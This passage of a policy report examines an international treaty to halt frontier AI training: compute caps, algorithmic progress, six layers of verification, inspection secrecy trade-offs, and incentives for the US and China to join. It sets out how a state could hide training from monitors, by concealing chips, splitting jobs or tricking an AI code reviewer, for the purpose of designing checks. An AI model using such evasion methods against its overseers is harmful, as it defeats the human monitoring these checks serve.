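The MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, although the governing council can object. But after three years of threefold annual improvement, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one to give the same assurance. With sixfold annual improvement, it would have to fall to less than a tenth of an H100, and a good gaming computer is already more powerful than that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong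 to try.

The draft restricts research as well as chips, partly because gradual progress in research reduces the compute needed to build AI. A sudden improvement would be worse because it would give little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A very different approach to AI might need so little compute that the chip limits would hardly matter.

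The draft would forbid members and their citizens from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing the banned research, even in countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The ban still looks like one of the weakest parts of the plan, because a few of those people could move to a country outside the treaty, and a new algorithm is far easier to send across a border than a thousand chips.

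### What could a state get without a large training run?

A state that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to download an open-weight one. A treaty could ban new releases but not recall the copies already made. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A state outside the treaty could adapt such a model to its own purposes with far less compute than training it required.

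A state that stole a closed model would reach the frontier immediately. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese companies will try harder to steal models if they lose their rented chips. Distillation is slower but already works well. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress says distillation is a large part of why Chinese models are only months behind, even though the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training.

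If members stopped building more advanced AI, outsiders would soon have little left to copy. A government that mainly fears superintelligence could therefore tolerate a good deal of copying. Copying would be unacceptable to a government that joined to protect its military lead, because its rivals would catch up while it held back its own AI development.

A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. A cap on training doesn't limit this extra compute. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, as an early sign that AI may depend less on large training runs in future, and they admit that this could weaken their plan. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while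 raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

Chip denial is probably less effective at stopping a state from running models than from training them. Huawei designed one of its 2026 chips, the 950PR, specifically for running models, which allowed it to use slower memory. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in raw compute but over 3 per cent in memory bandwidth, which often matters more when running a model. Even so, running a powerful model for millions of users takes many chips, whether its owner trained, copied or stole it.

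The greatest risk would arise if there were already models that could do much of the work of AI research. A state could then run them to develop better algorithms without breaking the cap on training. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would also have to control the running of such models, which would require more invasive inspections. This is one reason they want to stop before anyone has trained them.

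### A strong lever or a leaking one?

Supporters of chip controls point to how little computing power China can produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most people expected, and still found that its output of computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Even a hundredfold increase in production would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. This suggests that controls on manufacturing equipment have worked better than controls on finished chips, which people can smuggle across borders or rent abroad.

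Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that American chip controls moved capability to new places without stopping it. His main example is the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter controls. But SMIC's leading process is still in the 7-nanometre class, so the controls have largely held back the next generation of chips.

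The small gap between American and Chinese models is better evidence for Amir's view. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The companies could have got those chips only by renting or smuggling them. But all this happened under controls that China opposes, and fewer chips should get through under a treaty it had joined. Outsiders would also have less to copy, so a shortage of chips would hurt them more than it hurts China now.

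Chip limits would still become less effective over time. If an outsider had only a hundredth of the compute that leading developers use today, threefold annual improvement in algorithms would make up the difference in about four years, and sixfold improvement in about two and a half. Limits on research might lengthen this period, and members could use the time to tighten the treaty or make AI safer. But Scher and colleagues think it might take decades to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and chip limits alone would not last that long under any published estimate of algorithmic progress. Waiting to sign would also make the treaty harder to enforce, because the amount of new AI compute that chipmakers sell is doubling about every nine months, and each year's chips add to the stock that members would have to find.

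## Could hidden AI development be detected in time?

A country that joins the treaty will already have AI chips, so the other parties need to know where those chips are and what they are used for. Inspectors would check that the country truthfully describes the work at its declared data centres. They would also need to be confident that it has no undeclared ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides these tasks further by listing four ways to cheat. A state could lie about what a computing job at a declared site was, describe the job truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule, leave some jobs out of its declaration, or keep a whole cluster of chips secret. A careful cheat will choose the one least likely to expose it, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. For example, perfect monitoring of declared data centres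 would achieve little if a state could easily hide another one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the violator is a highly capable government that possesses the chips and has billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks. This makes verification harder than ordinary computer security, where the owner of a machine usually wants to protect it. They want checks that make a violation more than a hundred times as costly, for example by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long.

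### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of checks, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. The layers are meant for work that uses thousands of chips over several months, so smaller projects might escape them.

**Security features inside the chip.** Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of each job, showing, for example, which code and data produced a model. Chips could also require a regularly renewed licence to run, which would make hidden chips useless. These features give the most direct view of what a chip is doing, and many AI chips already have some version of them. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware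 flaw after the chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and each government would still have to trust the companies that designed and made the replacements. Scher and Thiergart think secure on-chip checks are at least two years away.

**Network taps.** Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A device attached to the network could record a random sample of this traffic, and a trusted computer could compare it with the work the state has declared. Inspectors could add taps to existing data centres, and both sides could examine the design. The best taps would need to read the very fast links between neighbouring chips, which would require redesigning some of the surrounding hardware. Researchers also lack a complete method for proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

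**Power meters and other sensors.** Inspectors could rerun random pieces of a declared job on chips they trust and check whether the results nearly match. They could then estimate how much computing the whole job needed and compare that with the electricity the data centre used. Suppose an operator declares that a job kept 10,000 H100s busy for 60 days, but inspectors calculate that it needed only 45. The unexplained 15 days amount to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, five times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run.

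Sensors can be simple, and inspectors could fit them to existing chips, but their estimates are imprecise. An error of 5 per cent over those 60 days would hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, so this layer works much better for enforcing a high compute cap than a low one. It also needs tests that can recognise faked results, and the analysis must be done on small "trusted clusters", groups of chips that both sides have secured.

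Whistleblower programmes could show employees parts of what their employer had declared and have them meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government could not easily keep them from reporting a lie. Such programmes need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project might have many people who could expose it. American financial regulators give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties they collect and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist in an authoritarian state might need asylum for a whole family as well as money.

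**Interviews.** Inspectors could question staff who do not want to reveal anything and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit. The method's success depends on how well people lie. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes research on them as an option.

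National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking to uncover a violation without the suspected state's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national governments. But a government may be unwilling to share its evidence with other parties, and weaker states would depend on what stronger ones chose to tell them.

The personnel-based layers are closest to being ready, but past experience is a reason for caution. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West had no clear account of it until one of them defected. AI projects may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

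Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in all six layers, but that cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical ones until much more research and testing is done. Little funding has gone to this work. They identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one promising family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million that funders announced in 2025 for related hardware.

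### How much do the layers add together?

Suppose each of the six layers has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation. A violation would then have a 70 per cent chance of escaping any one layer and about a 12 per cent chance (0.7^6) of escaping all six. Together, the layers would catch about 88 per cent of violations.

However, a single failure can defeat several layers at once. Suppose a state conceals some older chips when it joins the treaty. They have no built-in locks, and inspectors have not fitted them with taps or sensors, so only the three personnel-based layers remain and the chance of detection falls to 66 per cent. If the state also gives the work to a small, closely watched team, it weakens those layers too. If each layer then had a 10 per cent chance of detecting the work, the combined chance would be only 27 per cent.

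The difference could decide whether a state cheats. In the earlier example, a state would gain 100 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught. An 88 per cent chance of detection would deter that state, but a 66 per cent chance would not.

The layers can also reinforce each other. A state that tampers with its chips to defeat the technical checks needs engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the tampering. The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has tested these layers against a government trying to defeat them.

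### Finding what a state has not declared

Some checks could start almost at once. Scher and Thiergart propose that each state declare its AI data centres and list the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, count a random sample and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Governments could make this easier by moving chips into a few large sites. The technology already exists, but states would have to give foreign inspectors regular access to some of their most valuable buildings.

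Undeclared sites are harder to find, and Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, a state could not easily add to a secret stock after joining the treaty.

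The chips that already exist are the main gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for 15 per cent of the chips. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A government with full access to sales records, customs data and informants should be able to do better than researchers using public sources.

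Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first of a treaty's checks to fail. They report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, and suggest that looking for data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

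If tracking new chips works, the search for undeclared chips has to succeed only once, when a state joins. Inspectors caught the discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium at that stage. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly compare a state's first list of chips with manufacturers' reported sales, although this would miss smuggled chips.

A cheater might also split a forbidden job into smaller ones that each look lawful. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could probably spot this from what they already know about their customers. That would help a government catch a company, but it would help much less if the government itself was cheating and the cloud company worked for it.

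### Would the warning come early enough?

A compliant state is safe only if

detection time + response time < breakout time,

where breakout time runs from the first violation to a dangerous or decisive capability. In the earlier example, where one country took eight months to notice a violation and four to respond, it would have been safe only against a project that took more than a year.

The time a project takes depends partly on whether the cheat has to build a data centre first. xAI says it turned an old factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in 2024, then added another 100,000 in 92 days. Builders began work on a site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first racks of chips arrived about a year later. These companies were in a hurry and built in the open. Secrecy would probably slow construction, and a very large site would be hard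 to hide from the satellite observation described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

If a party that cheated built its site as quickly as xAI and filled it with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP about five months after construction began, and one of 10^27 FLOP after about 13 months. If the other parties needed four months to respond, they would have one month to discover the smaller project and nine to discover the larger one. With a 20 per cent chance of finding the site each month, they would have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the smaller project in time and an 87 per cent chance of discovering the larger one.

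A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would be close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. It would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP and nearly eight years to perform 10^27, not counting construction time. A party that uses fewer chips to avoid discovery therefore gives the other parties more time to find the site.

A state that used a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would not need to build a new one, and could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A four-month response would be too late even if inspectors noticed on the first day. They would need a way to stop the work immediately, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. A great power might not let foreigners do that, which is a question of enforcement.

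Nobody knows the true breakout time. A state that starts with a very capable model might need only a little more training to make it dangerous. A cap as low as the MIRI draft's leaves a wide margin for this uncertainty, but enforcing it requires detecting smaller clusters and smaller violations, which the available methods do least well.

### Research that needs only a few chips

The MIRI draft also bans some research into better algorithms, and Scher examines how states could check compliance with that ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups working on their own.

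All three could do a lot with very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. Developers had found about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Much of this work would fall below the MIRI draft's monitoring thresholds for clusters and training runs, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

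He lists 28 measures that could help. Some are meant to find secret projects through whistleblowers, spies, undercover operations and international search warrants. Others apply to companies that have declared themselves. Inspectors could work inside these companies full time, as regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep most of its secrets from the inspectors. This would work only if nobody could trick the AI reviewer or hide code from it.

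Scher also suggests reviewing the training on monitored chips for methods nobody has seen before. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips but then need thousands to use it. If the team used a monitored data centre, reviewers could notice the new method. Researchers often need more chips even to test an idea, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

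This protection fails if the team also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge. Such data centres would be even more dangerous if AI systems could do the research themselves, because hardly any experts would be left to report the cheating.

A legal ban would have some effect even without good detection. Scher guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative, and it applies better to companies and academics than to a government that has decided to break the ban.

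He remains uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research. Several of his measures don't yet exist in a usable form, and some that do have never had a real test. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no state has ever used this power.

### What inspection gives away

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

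War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, uses the dispute to argue that AI treaties face a political problem as well as a technical one. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not a finding from seismology. For the Soviet Union, every extra visit also gave American spies another opportunity.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare because verification conflicts with security. A state needs to see enough to be confident that its rival is complying, but the same access can show it where the rival is weak, which would help it in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the rival can safely allow enough access to satisfy the state, and often it can't. States have reason to fear giving this access, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence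 services had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. War on the Rocks describes work in which Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have one use, so satellites can count them. Equipment for making germ weapons also has civilian uses, and an inspector who checks a brewer's or vaccine maker's fermenter may learn commercial secrets.

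AI data centres share features with both. They are large industrial buildings that need a lot of power, but the same chips may do commercial work, scientific research and intelligence analysis. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how a company trains its models, which sites do military work and how quickly the country could put more chips to use.

War on the Rocks adds that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose inspectors receive only monthly totals of chip use, to protect the companies' secrets. The totals leave some doubt about what the chips did, so the inspectors analyse the totals with better software. A rival might use the same software, along with satellite pictures and job advertisements, to work out when a company will finish its next model. The company's government then asks to report less, and opponents of the treaty in the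 other country point to the new doubt and demand more inspections. States would also have to worry about what future AI systems could learn from data that had already been handed over.

The objection applies more strongly to some checks than to others. Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre's location is much less sensitive than the models inside it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. American inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory without seeing the production lines. Inspectors could similarly count chips at a gate, but they could not learn there what the chips were computing.

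Verifying a stricter rule can sometimes require less access. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off without seeing any code, but if a treaty allows some training and forbids the rest, they have to find out what each large job is. A halt would therefore expose fewer secrets than a detailed set of safety rules, although it would require governments to give up much more.

### Can inspectors check without seeing the secrets?

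Engineers have proposed several ways to give inspectors the answer they need without revealing the information behind it. In a trusted cluster, the inspecting side would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust their results, while the inspected side would control the room and everything that left it. The inspected side's models and data could go in for testing, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out.

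A chip feature called Confidential Computing has a similar purpose. Both sides agree on a program in advance, and the chip lets that program use their encrypted data without revealing it to either side. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The partners wanted the trial to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how well the technology would work against a hostile government.

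The two sides could agree on one simple public design for taps and sensors, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample to look for hidden parts. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor in a tamper-proof case that engineers could add to existing AI chips. They estimate that one version, which reports a chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install.

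Inspectors would not need to look at code if they limited the flow of data between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out relatively little text. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can still serve users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology.

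MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that such barriers need not be perfect. If data leaked at 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters out of a data centre would take more than three years. A state that cheats secretly must also get past every added detector, whereas an ordinary hacker may need to find only one mistake. This advantage disappears if the state no longer cares about being caught, for example because it is about to withdraw from the treaty.

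War on the Rocks says any system must let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It describes as conjecture the idea that AI monitoring could meet this standard against a determined government. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but a plausible design would still have to withstand an attack by an intelligence agency.

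The checks that states could use soonest, such as visits, interviews and inspectors with continuous access to the chips, are also among the most intrusive, while those that would best protect secrets still need years of work. A treaty signed soon would therefore demand the most openness when the parties trusted each other least. Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement could expose sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they think a race to superintelligence would be far worse. A government that saw less danger in the race would have more reason to refuse inspectors.

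## What would make states join a treaty and stay in it?

A state that refused inspectors and stayed outside a treaty could still gain from it. If the members' restraint makes an AI catastrophe less likely, outsiders are safer too, without accepting any limits themselves. Economists call this the free-rider problem. No world government can order a state to join, so the treaty's terms have to make membership worthwhile.

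The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Such agreements can be very small. Suppose ten countries can each refrain from a harmful activity. A country that refrains loses 2.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten refrain, each gains 7.5 overall. But a country that left while the other nine kept refraining would gain 9, so a treaty of ten would fall apart.

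A treaty of three countries would last because if one left, the other two would make a loss and stop holding back too, leaving all three with nothing. Members get 0.5 each, while the seven outsiders get 3 each. Together the ten countries get 22.5 out of a possible 75. If the benefit of each country's restraint rises to 1.3, holding back becomes worthwhile with only two members, so the lasting treaty shrinks to two. In Barrett's models too, many countries join only when cooperation adds little.

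AI may differ from the example, in which each country's restraint helps by the same amount. If a single reckless project could kill everyone, restraint by nine countries would achieve little without the tenth. A country that left would lose the treaty's whole benefit, so a treaty of all ten could last. This would be an assurance game with ten players, and it could fail if even one government doubted the danger. If the danger instead grows gradually with the number of projects, the free-rider problem returns.

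Barrett's remedy is to write terms that change what states gain by joining, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade bans.

### A club that taxes outsiders' trade

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club". Its members would keep the price of carbon emissions above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He preferred this to a tax on the carbon in imported goods, which would cover too little trade to put much pressure on non-members.

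Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs did almost nothing. At $25 a ton, a 2 per cent tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve most of the possible gains, and at $100 even 10 per cent could not sustain a large club. Downs and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their tariff example, that deeper commitments need stronger penalties.

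The penalties in Nordhaus's model are believable because the member countries that impose them gain a little. A small tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. Nordhaus also assumed that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

An AI club would probably need larger penalties. Suppose a country's exports to the members are worth 20 per cent of its national income. A 5 per cent tariff would cost it about 1 per cent of its income if its exporters absorbed the whole tariff and sold as much as before. That would outweigh a gain of half a per cent from staying outside. But Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise growth substantially for years. An extra percentage point of growth a year would make the country about 5 per cent richer after five years, and the members would need a tariff of about 25 per cent to offset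 that.

China withstood American tariffs that reached 145 per cent in April 2025, and answered with tariffs and export controls of its own. Designers of AI treaties have therefore looked for something that states outside a treaty need more than ordinary trade.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a new International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. To qualify, a country would need laws and regulators that met an agreed standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chain. They could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified countries. Enforcing both bans could be a condition of certification, so a country that ignored the bans would risk losing its own certificate.

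The plan borrows from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Researchers at the IMF estimated that inflows of foreign capital to listed countries fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of national income. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put the country on its blacklist, although Ukraine had asked it to. Such a body has more power over small economies than over large ones that its members still want to trade with.

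The import ban would also be hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether it would cover a car if an engineer in an uncertified country had used a chatbot to help design the door. A narrow ban would put little pressure on outsiders, while a broad one could eventually cover most manufactured goods and cost members a great deal. The plan also deals with civilian AI, so other governments would learn little from a certificate about a country's secret military projects.

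*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes access to advanced AI chips as the main incentive to join. Even states that disliked the rules of its Secure Chips Agreement would have a reason to take part, because they would want to keep buying the chips. Each kind of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Large importers without much AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the limits, according to the paper.

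The United States briefly tried sorting countries this way on its own. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that let close allies buy AI chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and denied them to adversaries. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better. Countries might resent a common standard less than a ranking made in Washington, because they could see what they had to do to qualify.

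If China stayed out, certification could still raise standards in much of the world but would not hold China to them. China could also offer other outsiders a way around the chip ban. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, and Washington hurried to make a counteroffer. If the United States stayed out, the club would lack the country whose companies design most AI chips, so it would have much less to withhold.

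### What the MIRI draft offers and threatens

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would have to pay to monitor countries that hadn't joined, even if those countries built nothing dangerous. MIRI expects this cost to be highest at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the expense. It would be hardest on small countries, which have less money and weaker intelligence services. Companies would also lobby against joining, because outside the treaty they could undercut competitors that had to comply, and they would keep the profits of a powerful AI without having to pay for the damage if it caused a catastrophe.

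MIRI therefore wants the United States and China to do much of the early monitoring, so that later members pay less. Members could use the coalition's computers for socially useful work, and richer members would give poorer members money and technical help. A country with few chips would get computing time in return for forgoing a frontier AI project, which it would not have had anyway.

Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines, and might find it harder to buy raw materials. Members would also ban imports of those countries' AI services. The draft's research ban applies to members' citizens abroad, so researchers who moved to a country outside the treaty to work on a forbidden project would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

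These terms would probably attract most countries, but many would give up very little by joining, so the number of members would be a poor measure of how much the treaty had achieved. Countries with large stocks of chips would face a harder choice. MIRI thinks most of them depend so heavily on trade with the United States, China or both that economic pressure would be enough.

That reasoning holds only if both the United States and China join. China already has millions of AI chips, so a coalition without it could offer it little computing time it needed, and denying it more chips would not keep it below the cap. A coalition without the United States would lack most of the world's AI compute. Smaller states matter too, but their absence would take longer to have an effect. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere,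 the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Treaties that wait for others

A conditional treaty can spare states from holding back while a rival refuses to join. They sign in advance, but the limits take effect only once the states named in the text have joined. In the illustrative game with a catastrophe cost of 100, each state did better by racing whatever the other did. But a state deciding whether to ratify a conditional treaty compares a payoff of 70 if both hold back with 44 if both race, so it has a good reason to ratify.

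If a treaty takes effect only after certain named states ratify it, each of those states has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries. Thirty years later it was still not in force, because the United States, China, India and several others had not ratified it.

A state that knows a treaty cannot take effect without it can ask for something in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough developed ones to account for 55 per cent of developed countries' emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

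A minimum share of the world's AI compute would be a poor condition for an AI treaty to take effect. Epoch AI estimates that China has only about a tenth of that compute, so the other countries could meet even an 85 per cent threshold without it. The treaty would have to name the United States and China as countries that must join before it takes effect.

A treaty's limits could take effect only when an agreed danger sign appears, such as a model that can do most AI research without human help. Governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could then sign the same text. Chinese policymakers who think runaway AI is a long way off would expect to give up nothing for years. But the company closest to the danger sign would have the most to lose from reporting it, and its government might also want to keep it quiet. Meanwhile, the number of chips in the world would keep growing.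 Unless inspectors were already in place when the sign appeared, the limits would begin before anyone could check compliance.

If a treaty cannot take effect without a particular major power and that power refuses to sign, the treaty achieves nothing, but the states that signed are no worse off. That would not reassure a government that thinks the AI race is likely to end in catastrophe, and it would want a way to change that power's mind.

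### Threatening to throttle

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein think China will not accept a pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a deal that binds both countries. The United States could apply this pressure to chips and rented compute, or to trade more widely.

Their objection to permanent second place makes sense if the race is as dangerous as its participants believe, because a government that feared annihilation for the loser could hardly agree to lose for good. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives a more ordinary reason, which is that China has been narrowing the gap with the United States in AI models and adding power stations much faster. A ceiling imposed now would hold China back just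 as these advantages began to matter.

In the illustrative game, if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a state that comes second gets 20, while a state that races with an even chance of winning expects 44. China would therefore refuse a deal that fixed it in second place, but it would accept an equal deal worth 70 without being threatened, unless it thought it was likely to win the race.

If American pressure cut China's chance of winning to one in ten, China would expect only about 15 from racing, so even second place would look better. But the United States would then expect about 73 from racing, slightly more than the 70 it would get from an equal deal. Pressure strong enough to make China sign could therefore make the United States less interested in an equal treaty. Chinese negotiators would also wonder whether the United States would ease the pressure once they had signed.

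### Would China believe the threat?

Recent events suggest that China would have reason to doubt it. In 2025 the United States and China each restricted exports that the other needed. Bown, in *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war over technology*, writes that the resulting shortages nearly forced carmakers worldwide to stop production. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, President Trump backed down because China's retaliation was effective.

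Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that afterwards the US administration held off new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyber-espionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. It had also shown that it would relax chip controls for money when, in August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026).

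A court ruling has also made broad tariffs harder to use. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise some of the highest tariffs, as Fair Observer's *The Illusion of the Grand Bargain* explains. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent tariff under another law. The ruling did not affect chip controls because they have a separate legal basis.

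The US government finished its rule on rented chips in November 2026, only hours before Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left for Asia. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how Bessent had pushed for months for tougher action while other advisers slowed it down.

China's commerce ministry said the restrictions broke the truce, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. A researcher at the ministry told The Straits Times (*China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*) that China was being patient and still had "many options". The United States can evidently tighten chip controls without immediate retaliation, though nobody yet knows how strictly it will enforce them.

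If China defied the threat, carrying it out would hurt the United States too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. China could also withhold the rare earths that go into guided missiles and drones. Mukherjee reports in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine their own leverage* that the economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci liken the situation to mutually assured destruction, because shared vulnerability deters both countries from cutting their economic ties completely.

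A US threat to cut off China's chips is more believable than a threat to cut off all trade, because many American officials want to deny China chips anyway. For the same reason, China might not believe a promise to restore the supply. China might doubt that the United States would ever start a full trade embargo, because it would be costly, but the United States would be glad to end one.

Washington could instead offer benefits for joining. Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which an American company has an AI that can do almost all remote work, and China, trailing in the race, threatens war unless development slows. To avoid war, the two countries agree to inspections that fall mostly on the United States, and China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains.

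American experts disagree about such offers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should refuse to relax chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, although he favours talks about extreme risks. China's record on trade promises somewhat supports his caution. Semafor's *How real are Trump’s China deals?* cites an estimate that China bought only 58 per cent of what it had agreed to buy in a deal during Trump's first term. Chips are also hard to take back, so the United States would lose less from a failed deal if it delivered them in stages, as inspectors confirmed China's compliance.

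### How long would it pay to stay?

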